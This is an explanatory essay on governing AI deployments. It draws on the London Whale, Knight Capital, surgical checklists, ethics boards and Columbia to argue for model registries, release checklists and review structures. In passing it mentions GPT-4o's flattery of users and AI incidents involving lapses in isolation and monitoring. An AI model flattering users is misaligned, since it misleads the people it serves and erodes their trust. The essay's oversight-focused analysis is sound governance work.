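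The model calculated value at risk (VaR), which at JPMorgan meant a loss that the portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in 20. In mid-January the investment office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million, pushing the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. In March 2013 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the new model had cut the office's VaR overnight from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach without the traders having to sell anything.

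An independent team, the Model Review Group, had examined the model first. The slides in JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) date its approval to late January, and formal approval followed on February 1. According to the task force's full report, published in January 2013, the reviewers had noted that the office calculated VaR in spreadsheets, using an error-prone manual process. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the report's description of staff copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another.

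The approval therefore came with an action plan. This table sets out what the reviewers required or relied on, and what the task force later found:

| What the approval required or assumed | Who could have checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The investment office would automate the calculation | The Model Review Group and the office's own risk staff | Neither followed up, and the manual process continued |
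| The model would use a specified pricing method | The Model Review Group | The office used its own software for one step, with a different method as its default, and reviewers learned of this only in May |
| Tests against past data showed that the model worked | The Model Review Group | It required only limited tests and did not analyze the results closely enough |

The action plan called for automation at about the same time as the approval, but the task force found that the reviewers had no basis for thinking this was possible. Follow-up is unlikely to work when nobody believes in the deadline. The Model Review Group and the office's risk staff may also each have assumed that the other was checking, much as Anthropic and its testing partner may have done with an open internet connection.

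The reviewers were under pressure too. On January 23 the trader who supervised the model's developer told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the group rushed its review as a result and may have been more willing to overlook the flaws. The developer had never built a VaR model, and the bank had not given him enough of the support he asked for.

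The best-known fault was in a formula. The spreadsheet was supposed to measure how much certain rates had changed, relative to the average of the old and new values. Instead, as Forensic Legibility's *Case 088* also recounts, it divided by their sum:

intended change = (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

calculated change = (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives 9.5% and the spreadsheet gives 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out half as large as it should have. This made the rates look steadier than they were, which lowered the VaR.

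The task force could not establish how much of the drop from $132 million to $66 million this error caused, when the error entered the spreadsheet, or whether it affected every instrument. The new model also used a different method, which could have reduced VaR even without a mistake.

Reviewers found the formula error only after the bank had decided to stop using the model. In early May, as losses grew, a member of the Model Review Group examined the office's pricing software and found that its default differed from the approved method. The difference had little effect on VaR, but after finding it the reviewer examined the rest more closely. On May 10 the bank went back to the old model and raised its figure for the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

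An accurate model might not have prevented the losses, because it would have shown just one more breach among many. The Senate inquiry counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and managers often responded by questioning the measure or raising the limit. But the new model removed the warning that had reached Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, who had approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit.

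Forensic Legibility argues that the deeper problem was letting the office propose a change to how its own risk was measured. The office had little to gain from finding an error that would put it back over its limit, which is a good reason to have someone else follow up on the conditions of approval.

According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a committee of the bank's board responded to the losses by asking for more systematic reports on model risk and model approval, and for internal auditors to examine the risk department more systematically. Better reports would help if they included unmet conditions of approval, because a list of only the model's name and status would have shown "approved" from February to May.

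### What an AI registry records

AI teams have software for keeping such lists. In MLflow, a widely used open-source tool, an engineer registers a model under a name, and each new set of weights gets the next version number. The entry links to the training run that produced the weights, which records its settings and test scores. Engineers can add descriptions and tags, such as the owner's name, but these are optional.

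Older releases of MLflow sorted model versions into stages: none, staging (for final testing), production and archived. Newer ones use aliases, which are labels that point to a version. If a company's software always loads the version labeled "champion", an engineer can move the label from version 7 to version 8, and the software will load version 8 the next time it starts. Amazon's SageMaker registry gives each version an approval status of pending, approved or rejected, and a company can set up its systems to deploy a version once someone approves it.

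These tools work well for finding which weights a program uses and for returning to an earlier version. But they treat the weights as the whole model, and much can go wrong outside the weights. A registry of weights would not have recorded any of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026.

System prompts and default settings are the most obvious omissions from a registry of weights. A company with 5 sets of weights, 10 system prompts and 3 levels of reasoning effort has up to 150 combinations, but its registry has only 5 entries. MLflow now has a prompt registry too, but two separate lists do not show which prompt goes with which weights. Giving each deployment one entry that names its weights, prompt and settings makes more sense than listing all 150 combinations, since most are never used.

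Internal uses can also go unrecorded. An employee may connect an approved model to new tools in an afternoon, or an agent may start an experiment that uses it, and neither step requires registering a new version. Test runs by outside partners are even harder to track, because the partner may keep the records and control the machines. The old bank guidance addressed a similar problem by having banks apply the same rules to vendors' models as to their own. The equivalent for an AI company would be an entry for every partner test, listing the owner, the safeguards the company has removed and the date someone last tested the isolation.

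Training environments often lack a common owner too, but they need a separate list, linked to the models trained on them, because adding thousands of environments to the list of deployments would make that list harder to read.

### What companies publish and what the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the models their customers can use, with retirement dates for old ones, and detailed safety reports on their major releases. The lists help customers but are not full inventories, because they leave out models used only inside the companies. Those models tend to become public only after an incident, as when Anthropic disclosed that one of its summer incidents involved a research model used only by staff. OpenAI may have good internal lists, but its plan to build a tool for finding and halting tests suggests that it could not do this quickly with the records it had in July.

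Few rules would oblige either company to keep a complete list. The main ones cover different things:

| Rule | Who lists | What they list | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Any organization that chooses to follow it | AI systems, in proportion to risk | It is voluntary |
| US federal use-case inventories | Government agencies | Each use of AI, every year | Private companies, and national security uses |
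| EU AI Act | Mainly providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring | Each system, in an EU database | Most internal uses at AI companies |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | A public report on each new model they release | A list of internal deployments |

NIST's framework comes closest to what banks had to do. It calls for a way to inventory AI systems and enough resources to maintain it. The accompanying playbook suggests making a specific person or team responsible for the inventory and recording contact details for the people involved.

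The EU's registration duty was due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027. The AI Act separately requires the Commission to publish a list of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, and requires their developers to keep technical documentation. The law may not cover models that a company uses only for research.

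SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A company has to know which models it uses internally to write an honest summary, but the law does not require it to show that it knows.

In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in their inventories. Only five inventories gave complete information on every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. In a separate audit, the GAO looked at the two cybersecurity uses of AI that the Department of Homeland Security had listed, and officials told it that one of them was not AI.

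California's state government had an even less informative list. A law required it to inventory the high-risk automated systems its departments used to make decisions about people. Nearly 200 state bodies responded, and none reported having one. The news site CalMatters pointed out in 2025 that the prison system used software to score how likely inmates were to reoffend, and that the unemployment office had used software to flag possibly fraudulent claims.

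The officials may have believed their answers. A system can be left off a list because one person decides that it doesn't meet the definition, and then nobody else can question that decision. The 2026 bank guidance has the same weakness, because it excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's VaR model as a whole would still count, but a bank might leave out a spreadsheet that only divides one number by another. It is safer to list doubtful cases with a short entry and a reason for treating them as minor.

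### A record for an internal deployment

The record below describes the deployment, as of October 15, of a fictional coding agent that a company uses only internally.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Coding agent for the data team, internal only |
| Owner and deputy | Ines Moreau; Karl Lindqvist |
| Purpose and limits | Writes and tests data-processing code. No customer data, no changes to training environments |
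| Weights | Version 14 |
| System prompt | Version 31, in use since October 12 |
| Default settings | Medium reasoning effort; reasoning kept for the whole session |
| Access | The data team's code and 20 test machines. No internet |
| Users | 46 employees, no outside partners |
| Safeguards removed | None |
| Monitoring | Automatic monitor reads every session and alerts the safety engineer on call |
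| Tests | Passed October 9, with weights 14 and prompt 30 |
| Approval | Dana Okafor, safety team, October 10 |
| Open condition | Confirm from inside the test machines that they cannot reach the internet. Karl to do by October 24, Dana to check. If late, the agent loses access to the machines |
| Related entries | Customer support assistant (same weights) |
| How to stop it | The owner, the deputy or the safety engineer on call can switch it off without asking |
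| Next review | January 10, or at the next change of weights or access |

The record shows that the agent passed its tests with prompt 30 but has been using prompt 31 since October 12. Nobody has tested the current combination. A registry of weights would show version 14 as tested and approved, which is true but misleading. In this record, anyone can see the mismatch by comparing two lines, and a program could check for it every hour.

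Unlike JPMorgan's action plan, the open condition assigns the work to one person and the check to another who does not use the agent, and it sets a consequence for missing the deadline. Losing access to the test machines is inconvenient enough that Karl will probably remember. The entry lists "No internet" under access, but the condition shows that this is still an assumption.

The field for related entries helps teams warn each other about problems. If the support team finds that version 14 behaves badly, Ines needs to hear about it, but without this link the team may not know that her agent exists. The field on stopping the agent gives the safety engineer authority to stop it at night, when Ines and Karl may both be asleep.

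Filling in 16 fields for every brief experiment would be excessive. For a one-day test with no access to anything important, the owner, purpose, versions, access and end date would be enough.

### Why a list goes stale

A record is usually right on the day someone writes it. Then an engineer changes the prompt, the owner moves to another team, or a tool gains access to more data. Suppose that each week 5% of the records that are still correct become wrong in some important way, and nobody fixes them. After t weeks, the share still correct is

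share correct = 0.95ᵗ

That leaves 51% of records correct after 13 weeks, 26% after half a year and 7% after a year. The list still looks complete because incorrect records look the same as correct ones.

Reviews keep this in check, at a price. If a company has 300 records, each review takes 15 minutes and the reviewer corrects every error, the results are:

| Time between reviews | Average share correct | Hours of review a year |
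|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 75% | 300 |
| 4 weeks | 93% | 975 |

Software can do much of this work with less human effort. The systems that run a deployment already contain the details of its weights, prompt and settings, so they can update those fields whenever something changes. People then only have to review what software cannot determine, such as whether the deployment's purpose has changed or its owner still takes responsibility for it.

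The owner should be a named person, because when a message goes to a team's shared address, each member can easily leave it to someone else. When the owner leaves the company, the staff directory can trigger an alert, and their manager becomes the owner until someone else accepts the job. The review date covers changes that don't trigger an alert, such as when an owner stops thinking about a deployment and so has no other reason to open its record.

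Neither helps with a deployment that never got onto the list. To estimate how many are missing, a company can compare the registry with an independent source, such as its bills for computing power. If the registry has R deployments, the bills reveal B, and M appear in both, then

estimated total = R × B / M

With 240 deployments in the registry, 200 in the bills and 160 in both, the estimated total is 300. The registry is therefore missing about 60, including 40 that appear in the bills and about 20 that appear in neither source. This method, which biologists also use to count fish, assumes that the two sources miss deployments independently. That is optimistic here, because a small, informal deployment is likely to be missing from both, so the true total is probably higher.

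A company can also make registration hard to avoid. Its systems could withhold computing power and access to weights from anything without a current record, and shut down internal deployments whose review date has passed. Cutting off a model that customers rely on over a missed review date would do more harm than good, so those overdue reviews should go to a senior manager instead. The company could also block a release until its record is up to date, which is less disruptive than cutting off a model already in use.

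## Checklists before release: surgery, Knight Capital and AI companies

An out-of-date record can hold up a release only if somebody looks at it beforehand. A release checklist is a fixed list of checks that staff must confirm before a release goes ahead. Each check is written down and has a set time, so nobody has to remember it while busy with something else. The checklist can also give someone the right to stop the release. A junior engineer may hesitate to tell a director that a launch should wait, but will find it much easier to say that a check on the list is unfinished.

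A checklist directs people's attention to a few things they chose in advance, without increasing how much they can attend to. So it does little about a fault that nobody thought to list.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, the surgeon says what might go wrong, and the team confirms that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms the count of needles, sponges and instruments.

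Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, reported testing the checklist at hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed patients in one to four operating rooms at each hospital before introducing the checklist and a similar number of new patients afterwards, and found that deaths fell by nearly half.

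Five years later, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined what happened when a whole province adopted checklists. Ontario's health ministry had required hospitals to publish how often they used one. For each of 101 hospitals, the researchers compared three months of operations before the checklist with three months after it, excluding the three months immediately before and after its introduction.

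| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant.

Results from individual hospitals in the smaller study suggest how a checklist might work. At one, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The staff presumably knew about antibiotics already, and the list made them give the drugs on time. This hospital improved by far the most. Excluding it, the overall complication rate fell from about 10% to 7%.

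The drop in complications at another hospital, from 11.6% to 7.0%, is harder to explain. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps, and staff there carried out all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. Conversations between team members may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure those. Something unrelated to the checklist may also have changed.

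### Why Ontario saw no clear benefit

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals used the checklist badly. The figures showing its use in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 came from the hospitals themselves. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory but staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with a completed checklist. Careful use may not explain this, because staff are probably least likely to finish a checklist in an emergency, when patients are also most likely to die.

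Ontario didn't require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational program or made some other special effort to introduce the checklist.

The studies' designs could also explain part of the gap. The eight hospitals had no comparison group, and each had a local project leader and a full-time data collector. People often work more carefully when they know they are being studied. The results were much the same whether or not an observer was in the room, but the teams still knew about the new checklist. Ontario's study was also a before-and-after comparison, and it relied on administrative records, which are poor at capturing complications but much better at capturing deaths.

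The remaining explanation is that the benefit was always smaller than the first study suggested. Ontario's 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a fall of nearly half. If the checklist caused the drop from 0.71% to 0.65%, it prevented about one death in every 1,700 operations, which would easily justify the few minutes it takes a surgical team.

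Later results are mixed as well. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American program after which infections from colorectal surgery fell by half but deaths did not change. Most likely, the checklist has a modest effect that depends on how well teams use it, and the first study exaggerated that effect. For a company that adopts a release checklist, the most useful lesson from Ontario is that near-perfect reported compliance is very weak evidence that the list works.

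### Knight Capital's missing server

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In summer 2012 it was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. The program required new code in Knight's order router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the release failed.

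The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. It reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if the old code was gone. In 2005 engineers had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since. A server that still had the old code would therefore keep trading after filling the order.

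From July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No written procedure required a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the missed server.

At about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

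When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not display limits, and nothing cut off trading automatically. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Engineers searched for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

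Knight lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC (2013) case.

### Which lines would have caught it

A checklist would have helped Knight only if it had the right lines:

| Line | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
| The technician confirms that the new code is installed | Probably not, because the technician presumably believed it was |
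| A second technician compares the code on all eight servers | Yes |
| The new code has passed its tests | No, because it worked correctly wherever it was installed |
| Staff install the code in stages | No. They did, but the orders that set off the fault began only on August 1 |
| A named person reads the error messages before the market opens | Probably, with almost an hour and a half to act |
| Engineers can go back to the old version | No. Going back spread the fault |
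| A named person may disconnect the router without asking | No, but it could have made the loss much smaller |

Several of the checklist items that fail, such as testing, gradual installation and a way to roll back, are standard good practice. They protect against faults in new code, but Knight's fault was in old code that everyone thought was gone. The SEC concluded that either a simple double-check or routing the emails into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the whole event.

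Knight had formal reviews. Its compliance staff listed the company's controls, eight senior employees certified them, and in March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate for the regulator. The certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied, and the chief executive didn't notice the difference. Staff also disagreed about whether some reviews required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed.

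In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a Knight trading desk used leftover test data in live trading, which cost the company nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added a line about test data to a disaster recovery checklist, but it did not ask whether other systems could also send out wrong orders.

### Who signs off an AI model

AI companies run many kinds of checks before release, including the code reviews and behavior tests that missed the faults in Claude Code and GPT-4o. Their published safety frameworks cover only the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons.

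OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, 2026, describes safeguards for three stages. During research, the company keeps models in isolated test environments. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets the company's rules for sign-off. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

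The process has affected OpenAI's decisions. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of test results, the company could no longer rule out Critical capability in its upcoming model Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first of its kind, and the need for stronger safeguards. In August, OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. These decisions came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, so they don't show how the company would act without a recent incident.

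In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the framework was on the way. A day earlier, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind this work in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that, under the 2025 version, the company might change its rules if a rival releases a high-risk system.

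Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), staff write a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months, collect criticism from colleagues, and send both to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer for approval. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

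Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest requiring board approval for any model above a certain capability. This would take little of the board's time, because few models would qualify. They also point out that Anthropic largely assesses its own work. An outside reviewer checks once a year whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Knight's staff were confused about what a review was for, whereas Anthropic at least states this limit openly.

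Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities. When a model reaches one, the company reviews the case for its safety before an external launch. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company also reviews large internal deployments.

### Changes that skip the full review

A full risk analysis can take weeks, so a company that makes 40 releases a day needs a rule for choosing which releases to analyze fully. The full analysis can catch problems only in the releases chosen under that rule.

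Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any it has already analyzed for certain severe risks. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of finding that the model poses significantly greater risk, so staff may be using the model before the analysis is public. The next Risk Report covers other releases. At the pace of early 2026, when Anthropic released a flagship model about every 33 days, one report would cover roughly three to five of them.

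New system prompts and default settings would rarely meet this test. None of the three changes that made Claude Code worse would have met it, and these frameworks don't measure flattery like GPT-4o's. That narrow scope is reasonable for policies about catastrophes, but it leaves the most common releases to ordinary product checks, which OpenAI promised to strengthen after the GPT-4o update.

The word "significantly" also leaves a lot to the company's judgment. A developer under pressure to launch may conclude that a model is only slightly better than the last, much as California's departments concluded that none of their systems was high-risk. It would help if the company recorded every decision that a full review is unnecessary, including who made it and why, and had someone outside the product team read a sample of these records.

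### Late reports and shorter tests

AI companies have released some models before publishing a safety report, or without a separate one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released its deep research tool to paying users in February 2025 and also published the safety report about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no separate report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

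A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, since the company may have tested on time and been slow to write up the results. But outsiders can't point out a gap in the tests until they read the report, and by then people are already using the model.

There is more direct evidence that companies have cut testing time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is plausible for tests that a computer can run overnight, but less convincing for faults that people find by exploring. One tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

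Missing a deadline can be the better choice. Anthropic's policy change log (2026) records that in 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because staff were improving them. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay did no obvious harm, and the company disclosed it itself. More worryingly, the company acknowledged in the same entry that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Those tests could have underestimated what the model could do, and a checklist would still have shown them as complete.

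### Telling a working checklist from a ritual

The simplest test of a checklist is how often it stops a release. If a share f of releases have a fault that the list covers, and staff catch a share c of those faults, then

chance of no stops in n releases = (1 − f × c)ⁿ

If 5% of releases have faults and staff catch 80% of them, the chance of getting through 100 releases without stopping one is under 2%. A company with that record either has unusually clean releases or a checklist that nobody takes seriously. The number of stopped releases can also fall for a good reason, because teams who know that a check is coming may fix problems first. It therefore makes sense to count releases that were changed or delayed because of the checklist, as well as those stopped at the last moment.

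A company can tell these cases apart by planting faults. In a rehearsal, a manager could leave the old code on one of eight servers and see whether anyone notices. A team that catches ten out of ten planted faults could still be missing up to about a quarter of such faults, so the company needs to repeat the exercise. Anthropic's policy includes a similar plan for adversarial testing of the company's own methods for auditing models.

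Someone from outside the team can also watch it go through the checklist. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes a scale, developed by hospital researchers, that observers use to rate how a team behaves while doing this. A company would probably learn more from sitting in on one release in 20 than from a compliance rate of 99%.

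The wording of each line matters too. A question that people can answer with "yes" is easy to answer without looking. These examples ask for something that the person has to go and find:

| Easy to tick | Harder to answer without looking |
|---|---|
| New code installed | How many of the eight servers have the new version? |
| Model passed its tests | Which weights, prompt and settings did we test, and which are we releasing? |
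| Testers consulted | What was each tester's strongest objection, in their own words? |
| Alerts in place | Who will read the alerts tonight, and when did they last answer a test alert? |
| Rollback ready | When did someone last switch back, and what happened? |

At Knight, an honest answer to the first question would have been seven. At OpenAI, answering the third would have told the people deciding on the launch about the testers' unease with GPT-4o, although they might have gone ahead anyway.

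A checklist also tends to grow, because adding an item is the easiest response to any accident. Each new item takes attention from the others, and a team that faces 60 will start ticking them off without checking. Software can take over the items that need no judgment, such as comparing the versions on eight servers, and block the release if the versions differ. The team then has time to discuss the testers' objections properly.

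## Central or distributed review

Somebody has to judge whether the answers on a release checklist are good enough. In central review, one body examines changes from every team before they go ahead. In distributed review, each team examines its own changes, usually under shared rules.

Independence is the best argument for central review. People who have spent a month on a change want to release it, and a reviewer on their team has the same deadline and manager, while a central reviewer does not. A central body can also hold every team to one standard, and because it hears from every team, its staff may notice when two teams have seen the same odd behavior. OpenAI brought its incident response under one protocol after early warnings about its agents did not reach the leaders in charge.

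Local reviewers, on the other hand, know which settings are fragile and what a normal result looks like, and they can get quick answers from the author. They can also start sooner, because they read only their own team's changes. Their number grows with the work, since every new team brings its own reviewers, while a central body grows only when somebody agrees to fund it.

### Ten teams and 120 changes a week

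Suppose ten teams each make 12 changes a week and each change takes an hour to review, for a total of 120 hours of work a week. A central body with three reviewers, each with 30 hours a week, can review 90 changes, so its backlog grows by 30 every week. After ten weeks, 300 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait more than three weeks. A fourth reviewer would raise capacity to 120 hours, but the backlog would still tend to grow because the reviewers would have no spare time. Five reviewers would be busy 80% of the time and could keep delays short unless the teams started making 25% more changes.

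Local reviewers keep up easily. Each team needs 12 hours of review a week, which one person can do alongside other work.

Local reviewers do much worse with combinations of changes. The 120 changes make 7,140 possible pairs. Each of the ten teams has 12 changes, which make 66 pairs, so only 660 pairs, about 9%, fall within one team. The other 6,480 combine changes from different teams, and no local reviewer reads both.

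A central body does better here, but by less than its supporters might expect. If the three reviewers divide 90 changes equally, each reads 30 and can compare 435 pairs, which gives 1,305 between them, or 18% of all pairs. To cover more, they have to tell one another what they have read, which leaves less time for reading. In this example, central review doubles the share of pairs that one person could compare, but leaves a quarter of the changes unread.

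### What surveys of software teams found

At many companies, a change advisory board, a committee from outside the software team, must approve the team's changes. DORA, a research program now run by Google, has surveyed software teams about this for years. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that teams that need approval from an outside board or a senior manager tend to deliver more slowly. It found no evidence that they have fewer failed changes.

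DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up their work and release it in large batches. More can go wrong in a large batch, and when something does, engineers have more changes to search through for the cause. DORA says its data supported this. It recommends that a colleague review each change as part of ordinary work, with automatic tests to catch problems early and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes.

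The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, uses earlier surveys to compare four approaches to change approval. It calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, teams that needed outside approval for every change performed worse. Requiring it only for high-risk changes had no significant relationship with performance. Teams that relied on review by colleagues or had no approval process did better.

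The good result for teams without any approval depends on how the surveys measured performance. Three of the four measures are about speed: how often a team releases, how long a change takes to go live, and how quickly the team recovers from a failure. Skipping review improves the first two almost by definition. Only the fourth, the share of changes that fail, comes close to measuring what oversight is for.

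Even that share is a flawed test of central review. Survey respondents estimate it themselves and can count only the failures they know about. Every failure also counts the same, so a board that let through many small outages but stopped one disaster would look useless.

The surveys can't show what caused what, either. A bank may set up a board after a bad outage, and companies are more likely to have one for systems that are old, fragile or important. If those systems would otherwise fail more often, equal failure rates with and without a board could mean that the boards work. A trial that randomly assigned teams to one arrangement or the other would settle much of this.

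Other research has similar findings to DORA's and some of the same weaknesses. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or failure rates, although effective change management in general correlated strongly with availability. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found such boards largely ineffective as a control at financial firms, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

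Taken together, this is good evidence that outside approval of every routine change takes a lot of time, and fair evidence that it prevents few ordinary failures. There is little evidence here about rare and severe failures. DORA still considers a central board useful for keeping teams informed of one another's changes and for decisions that weigh speed against business risk.

### One ethics board for many hospitals

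Medical research in the United States has moved from local review to central review. Before a study on people can begin, an ethics committee called an institutional review board has to approve it. If a trial ran at 20 hospitals, each hospital's board used to review the same plan. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* describes these reviews as burdensome, duplicative and sometimes contradictory. US rules now require a single board to review most federally funded research that takes place at more than one site.

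Supporters of single-board review wanted better protection for patients as well as less paperwork. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* cites a 2010 editorial by Jerry Menikoff, who argued that having many boards review one study dilutes responsibility so much that participants may face undue risks. Local review of an AI model's shared parts, such as its weights, could fail in the same way.

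Good before-and-after evidence on the US rule is hard to find, so it is unclear whether the rule has made approval faster or research safer. Some older results, and some from other countries, give reason for caution about assuming that it speeds up approval.

In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, published before the rule, 14 American sites each submitted the same study to their own board. The sites took 45 days to submit the study, the boards approved it an average of 14 days later, and the sites took another 30 days to start it. A single board could therefore have saved at most about 14 of the 89 days unless it also shortened the preparation. The reviews were broadly similar. The researchers attributed this to the nature of the study and the materials they had given each site, so reviews of a more contentious study might have varied more.

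A European study found central approval slower. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* followed a single observational study of brain injury across many countries:

| Type of approval | Centers with data | Median days to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Local board only | 10 | 50 |
| One central approval that covered the whole country | 16 | 98 |
| Central approval, then extensive local review at other centers | 17 | 189 |

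Countries differ in many ways besides their ethics boards, and ten centers is a small group. Speed is also a poor measure of quality, and the centers in Serbia and Romania that got approval in one day may not have had a very thorough review. Still, the slowest arrangement suggests that a company that sets up a central body and keeps every team's full review may end up with both delays.

The most common worry about the US rule is that a distant board doesn't know local conditions. *Local context review by single institutional review boards* points out that hospitals are supposed to send the board relevant local information, but nobody has clearly specified what that includes. A central reviewer of AI models has the same difficulty. The reviewer knows only what the team wrote on the form, and the team may leave out an important detail because it takes that detail for granted.

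### The Columbia board's case for independence

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) includes a chapter on how NASA oversaw safety, with probably the best case anyone has made for an independent central authority.

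NASA's arrangement was mixed, with headquarters setting safety policy and each program deciding how to carry it out. The shuttle program was responsible for its own schedule, costs, safety and technical requirements, and could waive the requirements when it needed to. It also bought its safety staff's time from NASA's regional centers, so the staff depended on the program they were checking. One safety official held four roles across the program, a center and headquarters, which required him to assess his own work independently.

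NASA listed 4,222 hazards involving parts whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Under this arrangement, it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three quarters, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Some may have been reasonable, because NASA granted waivers for parts it could not redesign or replace, but no one independent of the launches was judging which ones were.

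The Columbia board recommended a new technical authority that would own the requirements, have sole power to waive them, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

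In support, the report describes three organizations with independent technical authorities and good records. The US Navy's reactor program had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force, worked on launches that failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are weaker than they look because military and commercial rockets differ in more than who checks them. The board also picked organizations already known for safety, so it would have left out any with the same structure and a bad record.

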